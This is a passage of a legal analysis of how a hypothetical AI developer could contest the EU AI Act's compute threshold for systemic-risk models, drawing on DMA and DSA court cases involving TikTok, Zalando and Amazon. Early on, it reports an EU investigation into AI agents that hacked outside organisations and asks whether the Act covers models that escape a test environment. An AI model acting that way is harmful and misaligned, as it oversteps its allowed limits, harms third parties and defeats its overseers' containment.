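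Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had enforcement powers to demand information, access models to test them, require developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover. It still prefers to start with technical talks.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests, on safety, security and outside evaluation, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Office is not known to have used either set to dispute how a developer classified its model.

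A dispute about which models the Act covers may come first. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research and development before putting them on the market. But the Commission considers a model's life to begin with its main training run, and wants to be notified even earlier. If a court followed the definition instead, a developer could avoid the duties for general-purpose models for as long as it kept a model in the laboratory.

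The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that mainly postponed rules on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and policing. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page shows no change to the rebuttal procedure. The amendment also banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* describes the ban as covering systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable safety measures, so a developer with good filters has a defence in the EU that Minnesota's law does not clearly give it.

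### Suing over the threshold

A developer that thinks the 10^25 presumption is itself unlawful has to use the EU's own courts, because national courts cannot strike down EU legislation. No company is known to have brought such a case over the systemic-risk rules. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which sets out who may sue and when, offers Calder these routes:

| Route | What Calder attacks | Main obstacle | What a win brings |
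|---|---|---|---|
| Action against the Act (Article 263) | The presumption itself | Calder lacks "individual concern", and the deadline has passed | The rule falls for everyone |
| Action against a delegated act (Article 263) | A new threshold set by the Commission | Calder must sue within about two months | The new threshold falls for everyone |
| Action against a decision (Article 263) | The Commission's decision on its model | Judges defer on technical questions | The Commission must decide again |
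| Plea of illegality (Article 277) | The rule behind that decision | Calder needs a decision to contest first | The court disregards the rule in Calder's case |

An action against the Act is the nearest equivalent to an American facial challenge, but companies can almost never bring such an action. Under Article 263, a company can challenge an act not addressed to it only if the act is "of direct and individual concern" to it, with one exception for rules below the level of legislation. The Court of Justice explained individual concern in *Plaumann v Commission* (1963). The Commission had refused Germany's request to lower its duty on imported clementines from 13 to 10 per cent, and an importer sued. The Court held that the refusal did not concern the importer individually, because anyone could import clementines at any time.

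Anyone may legally train a large model too. Calder would fail this test even if it were the only company above the threshold on the day it sued, because others could cross it later. Exceptions are rare. In *Codorníu v Council* (1994), a Spanish maker of sparkling wine was allowed to challenge a regulation that reserved the word "crémant" for wines from France and Luxembourg, because in 1924 it had registered a trademark containing the word. Calder has nothing comparable to set it apart from other developers.

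Since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, a company has been able to challenge a "regulatory act" without showing individual concern, if the act concerns it directly and needs no implementing measures. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami v Parliament and Council* (2013), a challenge by seal hunters and others to a ban on trade in seal products, the Court held that regulatory acts do not include legislation, so this exception does not cover the AI Act. The two-month deadline for challenging the Act also passed in autumn 2024, before most of its rules applied.

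The exception could still help Calder if the Commission changed the threshold, which it may do by delegated act, not legislation. If it lowered the threshold to 5 × 10^24, a developer with a model at 7 × 10^24 could sue at once, arguing that the new duties apply to it automatically. The Commission might reply that its decisions on developers' arguments are implementing measures. The Court has not decided whether they are under the AI Act.

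### Suing over the decision

If the Commission rejects Calder's arguments, none of these obstacles applies, because the decision is addressed to Calder. Calder then has about two months to ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the decision. The case would resemble an American as-applied challenge, except that Calder would mostly argue that the Commission had misapplied the Act and would not need to invoke a constitutional right.

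EU judges normally overturn a complex technical assessment only for a manifest error, but they are stricter about how officials reached it. *Technische Universität München* (1991) is a good example because it also involved an exemption that depended on a technical comparison. A German university had imported an electron microscope from Japan. Scientific instruments were exempt from customs duty if no equivalent was made in the European Community, and the Commission decided that one was. The Court of Justice found that decision invalid because the Commission's experts lacked the necessary scientific knowledge, and the Commission had not let the university put its case and had given inadequate reasons.

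Calder could use this ruling if officials ignored its benchmark results or relied on a comparison model without telling Calder which one. It could also argue that the guidelines misread the Act, since Article 52 does not mention safeguards.

If Calder won, its case would go back to the Commission, as WAIT Radio's went back to the FCC. Its duties would normally continue until the court ruled, because bringing an action does not suspend the Commission's decision. A judge can suspend the decision, but only if Calder shows that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and losing money is rarely enough. Calder would struggle to show such harm because it can go on selling its model.

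If the Commission never answers, Calder has a slower remedy under Article 265. It can formally call on the Commission to act, then sue if the Commission has not taken a position within two months.

### The plea that the rule is illegal

Calder can also challenge the threshold in its case against the decision. Article 277 lets a party to proceedings in which a general rule is at issue argue that the rule is unlawful, even after the deadline for challenging it directly has passed. The rule must be the legal basis for the decision or closely connected to it. The 10^25 presumption would meet this test if the Commission had relied on it.

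The argument can be as broad as an American facial challenge, but the remedy is narrow. If the court agrees, it disregards the rule in Calder's case and annuls the decision, but the rule formally stays in force. Other developers could cite the ruling, and the EU would be under strong pressure to amend the Act. The Court of Justice can declare the rule invalid with general effect if a national court refers the question to it under Article 267. Such a referral might arise from a contract dispute between Calder and a European customer over who should pay for the evaluations.

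Calder's best ground would be proportionality, the principle that EU rules must suit their aim and go no further than necessary. Recital 111, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, supports this argument because it provides that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and risks and should change as algorithms improve. To argue that compute is no longer a strong predictor, Calder could use much the same evidence of poor fit that it would bring against the American state laws. It could then argue that the Commission should have adjusted the threshold.

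The plea would probably fail. The Court of Justice gives the EU legislature wide discretion on technical and economic matters and tends to intervene only if a measure is manifestly inappropriate. The rebuttal procedure also makes the threshold easier to defend, as the possibility of a waiver did for the American broadcasting rules. That defence would weaken if the Commission rejected every rebuttal, but a court could then annul the rejections and leave the threshold in place.

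## EU platform cases: companies that argued their way out of a numerical threshold

EU judges have not yet ruled on a developer's challenge to an AI threshold, but they have heard from large online platforms that crossed a legal size threshold and argued that they did not pose the risk the law targets. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restrains "gatekeepers", companies that control how businesses reach consumers online. A platform above its thresholds can try to show that it is not a gatekeeper. Several services have escaped the DMA, but TikTok has not. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which makes the largest platforms manage risks such as illegal content, has no equivalent procedure. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU falls under its strictest rules even if it claims to be safe. Zalando and Amazon have so far failed to escape those rules.

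### How the Digital Markets Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper

Under the DMA, a company is a gatekeeper if it meets three requirements stated in words. The Act presumes that a company meets each requirement if it passes certain numerical thresholds.

| Requirement | What triggers the presumption |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU market | Annual EU turnover of €7.5 billion for three years, or a market value of €75 billion in the last year, with the service available in at least three member states |
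| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and consumers | 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| An entrenched and durable position | Passing both user thresholds in each of the last three years |

Under Article 3(5) of the DMA, a company can send the European Commission "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, "exceptionally", it does not meet the requirements for gatekeeper designation even though it meets the numerical thresholds. If the arguments do not "manifestly" call the presumptions into question, the Commission can reject them immediately. If they do, it can open a market investigation. The AI Act's rebuttal rule also uses "sufficiently substantiated arguments" and "exceptionally", and the Commission's guidelines on that rule add "manifestly". Rulings on the DMA are therefore probably the best available guide to how judges would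 treat an AI developer.

### TikTok's rebuttal

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, sent its arguments to the Commission in July 2023. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the threshold. In September 2023 the Commission designated ByteDance as a gatekeeper without opening an investigation, and ByteDance sued in the EU General Court. By then it accepted that it had passed every threshold, so *Judgment of the General Court* (2024), which dismissed the case, deals almost entirely with its argument that it should not be a gatekeeper despite passing them.

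ByteDance first argued that it had little impact on the EU market because its European turnover was below €7.5 billion and its high market value came mostly from China. The court replied that a company can use money earned in China to grow in Europe. ByteDance also claimed that cultural and regulatory barriers kept its Asian businesses out of the EU, but it did not prove that these barriers stopped it from using its wealth there. TikTok's European revenue was also rising fast.

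ByteDance also argued that TikTok was not an important gateway because it had no "ecosystem" of connected services like Meta's. The judges accepted that an ecosystem can matter, but TikTok had reached about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram within a few years, apparently without one as large as Meta's.

ByteDance also relied on multi-homing, or using several competing services at once. By its figures, about 82 per cent of TikTok's users also used Instagram, while only 48 per cent of Instagram's users also used TikTok. ByteDance thought the difference showed that TikTok did not lock people in, but the court attributed it to Instagram's head start in Europe. The arithmetic supports the court, because both percentages describe the same people, who are a larger share of TikTok's users because TikTok is smaller. If 82 per cent of TikTok's 125 million users, about 102 million people, make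 up 48 per cent of Instagram's users, Instagram has roughly 214 million.

The judges added that people may use two networks very unequally, and ByteDance had given the Commission no data on how much time they spent on each. In ByteDance's data, more than 65 per cent of each network's users also used two others. If such multi-homing were enough to rebut the presumption, almost no social network could be a gatekeeper, although the DMA expressly covers them. A developer who argues only that compute is a poor measure of danger would meet the same objection, because that argument would exempt every model above the threshold.

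Finally, ByteDance pointed to Meta's Reels and Google's Shorts, which had copied TikTok's short videos and grown quickly, though TikTok had kept growing too. The court answered that the DMA mainly concerns whether non-gatekeepers can compete, and Meta and Google are both gatekeepers.

### How much proof a rebuttal needs

ByteDance argued that raising doubts should have been enough, at least to open an investigation. The court disagreed because of the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in Article 3(5). A company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are in question, though it need not disprove them conclusively.

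The judges were more lenient about the kind of evidence a company may use, which does not have to be numerical as long as it relates directly to one of the three presumptions. ByteDance's general complaints failed this test. It had argued, for example, that the cost of compliance would hurt a challenger that the DMA was supposed to help. Calder's argument would also fail if it told the Commission that evaluations are expensive for a small developer.

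ByteDance showed that the Commission had made several mistakes, and the court excused all of them.

| The Commission's mistake | Why it did not change the result |
|---|---|
| It called ByteDance's low EU turnover irrelevant | Low turnover could not rebut the presumption alone, and ByteDance's related arguments had failed |
| It treated the ecosystem argument as if it concerned only advertising | TikTok's growth answered the argument anyway |
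| It called the evidence about advertising irrelevant | It had also found, correctly, that the figures left out many of TikTok's business users |
| It never told ByteDance that it thought TikTok was part of an ecosystem | It had other reasons that held even if there was no ecosystem |

EU courts annul a decision only if the mistake could have affected the outcome. The last mistake breached ByteDance's right to be heard. On that point, the company had to show only that a different decision was not entirely ruled out, and it failed. A developer who sues over a rejected rebuttal therefore has to successfully challenge every reason that would be enough on its own to justify the rejection. The German university that won its case about an electron microscope was in a better position because the weakness of the Commission's experts undermined the whole decision.

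In court, ByteDance presented new evidence that TikTok had only 5 to 10 per cent of the combined users of nine platforms. The judges refused to consider it because ByteDance had not given it to the Commission. They reasoned that the DMA requires quick decisions (the Commission normally has 45 working days) and that a company must send its arguments with its notification. They also thought ByteDance had compared TikTok with the wrong services, since YouTube, for example, belongs to a different category under the DMA.

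*Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, an analysis on a Wolters Kluwer competition law blog, concedes that a company can hardly foresee how much evidence it will need when it has only one chance to submit it. Calder faces a harder version of this problem because it must notify the Commission before its model exists, so it should send its test results as soon as it has them. A court might be more lenient with Calder than with ByteDance, because the AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission's decision and speed would be a weaker reason to ignore late test results.

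ByteDance offered to drop some of its claims to get an expedited procedure, and the court ruled eight months after it sued. The court refused to suspend ByteDance's designation in the meantime. Amazon's challenge to its own designation was not expedited and took more than two years. A developer whose model will be out of date in a year should probably also offer to drop some claims to get a faster ruling.

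The Court of Justice heard ByteDance's appeal on 12 May 2026. ByteDance's lawyer told the 15 judges that 70 to 80 per cent of TikTok's users also use several other platforms, as CNA's *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* reports. The Commission's lawyer replied that particular groups of users may still depend on TikTok. According to Wolters Kluwer, ByteDance also argued that Article 3(5) sets two standards of proof, a lower one for getting an investigation and a higher one for escaping designation outright.

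On 15 October Advocate General Andrea Biondi, the court's adviser in the case, recommended that the judges dismiss the appeal. The judges follow such opinions in around four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. No ruling is known as of early December 2026.

### The rebuttals that worked

The Commission has accepted some rebuttals without an investigation, including Samsung's for its web browser in 2023. It investigated Microsoft's Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service, and Apple's iMessage, then decided not to designate any of them. According to Wolters Kluwer, every company whose rebuttal led to an investigation kept its service out of the rules. That explains why ByteDance fought so hard over the standard for opening an investigation.

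The TikTok judgment describes some of the evidence that persuaded the Commission in Microsoft's case. Microsoft's data showed that Bing had 3.6 per cent of all search activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search, while Edge had 5.8 per cent of browser activity and was ten times smaller than Chrome. TikTok, by contrast, was about half the size of its two main rivals, and ByteDance had submitted no comparable data about its share of the whole market. The judges added that the Commission must assess each case individually, so ByteDance could not rely on the Microsoft decision without showing that the two situations were alike.

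The judgment does not discuss iMessage. Apple faced the same legal question, whether its service was an important gateway for businesses to reach consumers, and presumably succeeded by showing that few European businesses depend on iMessage. ByteDance won a similar argument in May 2024, when the Commission accepted that TikTok's advertising service was not an important gateway even though it had passed the thresholds. A company can therefore win a rebuttal for one service and lose it for another on the same platform.

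The successful arguments concerned how important a service was compared with its rivals. Good behaviour would not have helped, because under the DMA's explanatory text the Commission should disregard claims that a company's conduct is efficient. For AI models, the Commission similarly refuses to count a developer's safeguards.

The ratios should worry Calder a little. Its cheaper model scored half as much as the best models on the programming benchmark it planned to send the Commission, which is roughly TikTok's ratio. But benchmark scores can't be compared directly with market shares, because half of Instagram's audience is still a vast number of people, while a model that solves half as many hard tasks may be a generation behind and of little use to an attacker. Calder should explain this in its arguments, and preferably show which tasks its model fails and how long ago the best models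 could first do them.

The choice of comparison matters too. TikTok looked small when ByteDance added up the users of nine platforms, and a model that matches the best models in chemistry would look weak if its developer averaged that score with its scores on 19 tests it fails. An official who knows the TikTok case would ask for the 20 results separately.

A successful rebuttal does not always end the dispute. Opera, which makes a rival browser, has asked the General Court to overturn the decision in Microsoft's favour. Apple sued over the Commission's classification of iMessage as a messaging service, even though iMessage had escaped designation. On 8 July 2026 the General Court ruled this part of Apple's case inadmissible, according to MacRumors' *Apple Loses EU Fight Over App Store Gatekeeper Label* (2026), presumably because Apple had nothing to gain from it. The court also dismissed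 Apple's challenge over the App Store and the iPhone's operating system, iOS.

### A threshold with no rebuttal

The DSA's threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population. A platform above it must assess and reduce the risks it poses to society, pay for an independent audit, publish a searchable library of its advertisements and pay the Commission a supervisory fee. Since the Act has no rebuttal procedure, a company that considers itself harmless can dispute its user count or challenge the threshold.

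Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock and also lets other companies sell through its site. Only the second activity makes it an online platform under the DSA. The Commission counted all of its roughly 83 million monthly users. Zalando wanted to count only the people who had seen other sellers' products, which it put at 31 million, according to RPC's *European Commission dismisses Zalando's VLOP appeal under the Digital Services Act*. That would have kept it well below the threshold.

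In September 2025 the General Court ruled against Zalando, though it accepted that Zalando's own sales did not make it a platform. According to the Law Society Gazette's *Court dismisses Zalando's EU challenge*, Zalando could not distinguish the users who had seen other sellers' products from those who had not, so the Commission could treat all of them as having seen those products.

The same problem could arise with compute. Suppose a group of Calder's chips performed 1.3 × 10^25 operations in one month, including 4 × 10^24 for an unrelated project. If Calder can prove this, its new model took 9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If it kept a single log for both projects, the Commission could cite the Zalando ruling and count the whole amount. Keeping good records takes less work than a rebuttal and raises no question about safety.

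Zalando also argued that the threshold violated the principles of legal certainty, equal treatment and proportionality, but the court rejected all three arguments. heise online's *Classification as VLOP* reports the court's view that marketplaces with more than 45 million users pose a high risk. Zalando said it would appeal and maintained that its business did not pose systemic risks (Brandstätter, 2025, *Zalando to appeal court judgement on EU digital service law categorization*).

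### Amazon's attack on the threshold

Amazon asked the court to annul its designation, arguing that the threshold was unlawful for marketplaces. It did not dispute its user numbers, which it had published itself. The Commission replied that Amazon was really complaining about the duties that follow from designation, which was not a proper ground for challenging the decision. In the EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2025), the judges let Amazon challenge the threshold because the Commission had applied it to Amazon and the designation depended on it. An AI developer could cite this ruling if it contested the 10^25 presumption in the same way.

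The court also agreed with Amazon that the duties interfere with the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. The interference was lawful only if it was proportionate. Because the law involved political and economic choices, the judges asked only whether the interference was "manifestly inappropriate", and they rejected each of Amazon's arguments.

- Amazon said that marketplaces cannot pose "systemic" risk because, unlike banks, they do not form a system in which one failure spreads to the others. The court answered that the DSA is concerned with risks to society as a whole.
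- It said that its advertisements and customer reviews mostly concern products, so they pose little threat to elections or children. The court pointed out that Amazon's own rules forbid political advertisements and ones that show children in danger, which would be unnecessary if nobody tried to post them.
- It said that illegal products are more common on small marketplaces, because large ones protect their reputations. The court replied that Amazon admitted such products could appear on large ones too, where more people can buy them.
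- It proposed a rebuttable presumption like the one in the DMA. The court held that the existence of a milder option does not make a law disproportionate, and that judging platforms case by case would be slower and more expensive, which Amazon had not disputed.
- It complained of the cost, but gave no estimate of what the changes to its computer systems would cost.

The second answer is a problem for any company that cites its own precautions, because the judges treated Amazon's rules as evidence that the danger existed. An AI developer that describes a filter that blocks questions about chemical weapons may be admitting that its model could answer them. A better argument would be to show that the model gives poor answers without the filter.

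Amazon argued that the DSA breaches equal treatment because it treats marketplaces like social networks, although their risks differ, and treats large marketplaces more strictly than small ones. EU law forbids treating different cases alike, or like cases differently, without an objective reason. Here, too, legislators have wide discretion, and a court will intervene only if the distinction is arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate. The judges found that marketplaces pose several of the risks the DSA lists, so legislators could put them in the same class as social networks. Amazon lost its whole case. Courthouse News Service summarised the ruling as saying that the EU does not have to tailor its digital rules to each company.

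In September 2023, before the main ruling, the president of the General Court let Amazon postpone publishing its library of advertisements until the case was over. The vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed this in March 2024, giving more weight to the DSA's aims than to Amazon's commercial losses. Tar (2026) reported in February, in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, that Amazon has appealed against the main ruling. No decision on the appeal is known.

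### User numbers and training compute

Amazon's loss makes a challenge to the AI Act's threshold look harder. Amazon objected to a rule with no exceptions and asked for a rebuttable presumption, which AI developers already have. Judges who thought the rule without exceptions was proportionate would be unlikely to strike down the milder one. The ruling also suggests that the EU could abolish the AI Act's rebuttal procedure without breaching the principle of proportionality, because deciding individual cases takes time and money.

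However, compute is a weaker proxy than the number of users. The DSA is concerned with how much of the population a platform's problems can reach, and the user count measures that almost exactly. Amazon could not deny that a dangerous product is available to more people on a site with 45 million users than on one with 45,000. Training compute is one of the things that make a model capable, and capability is one of the things that make it dangerous. Neither relationship always holds, as the Calder and Brindle models show.

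A platform also loses its designation if it stays below 45 million users for a year. The amount of computation used to train a model can't fall in the same way, so a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations will still have that total even when free models are far better.

These differences would give Calder better evidence than Amazon had, but the evidence might come too late to defeat the threshold. EU judges generally assess a law on the information available when legislators adopted it. In *Jippes* (2001), the owner of a few sheep and goats wanted to vaccinate them against foot-and-mouth disease despite a general ban on vaccination. The Court of Justice upheld the ban and said it would fault legislators' predictions only if they were manifestly wrong given what was known at the time. In 2024, compute was a reasonable guide to which models were the most capable. Kaplan's statement about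 Anthropic's 2026 models would be more useful in a case about the Commission's failure to update the threshold since then, or in a rebuttal.

The platform cases offer the least guidance on a ban on release. The General Court noted that the DSA's duties do not prevent a marketplace from doing business, and the AI Act does not keep a developer's model off the market either. If the EU copied the ban in Calder's home state, Calder could argue that the law eliminates the business itself. Judges might still defer to legislators on whether large models are dangerous, but it would be much harder to justify refusing to look at the test results just because doing so would be slow and expensive.
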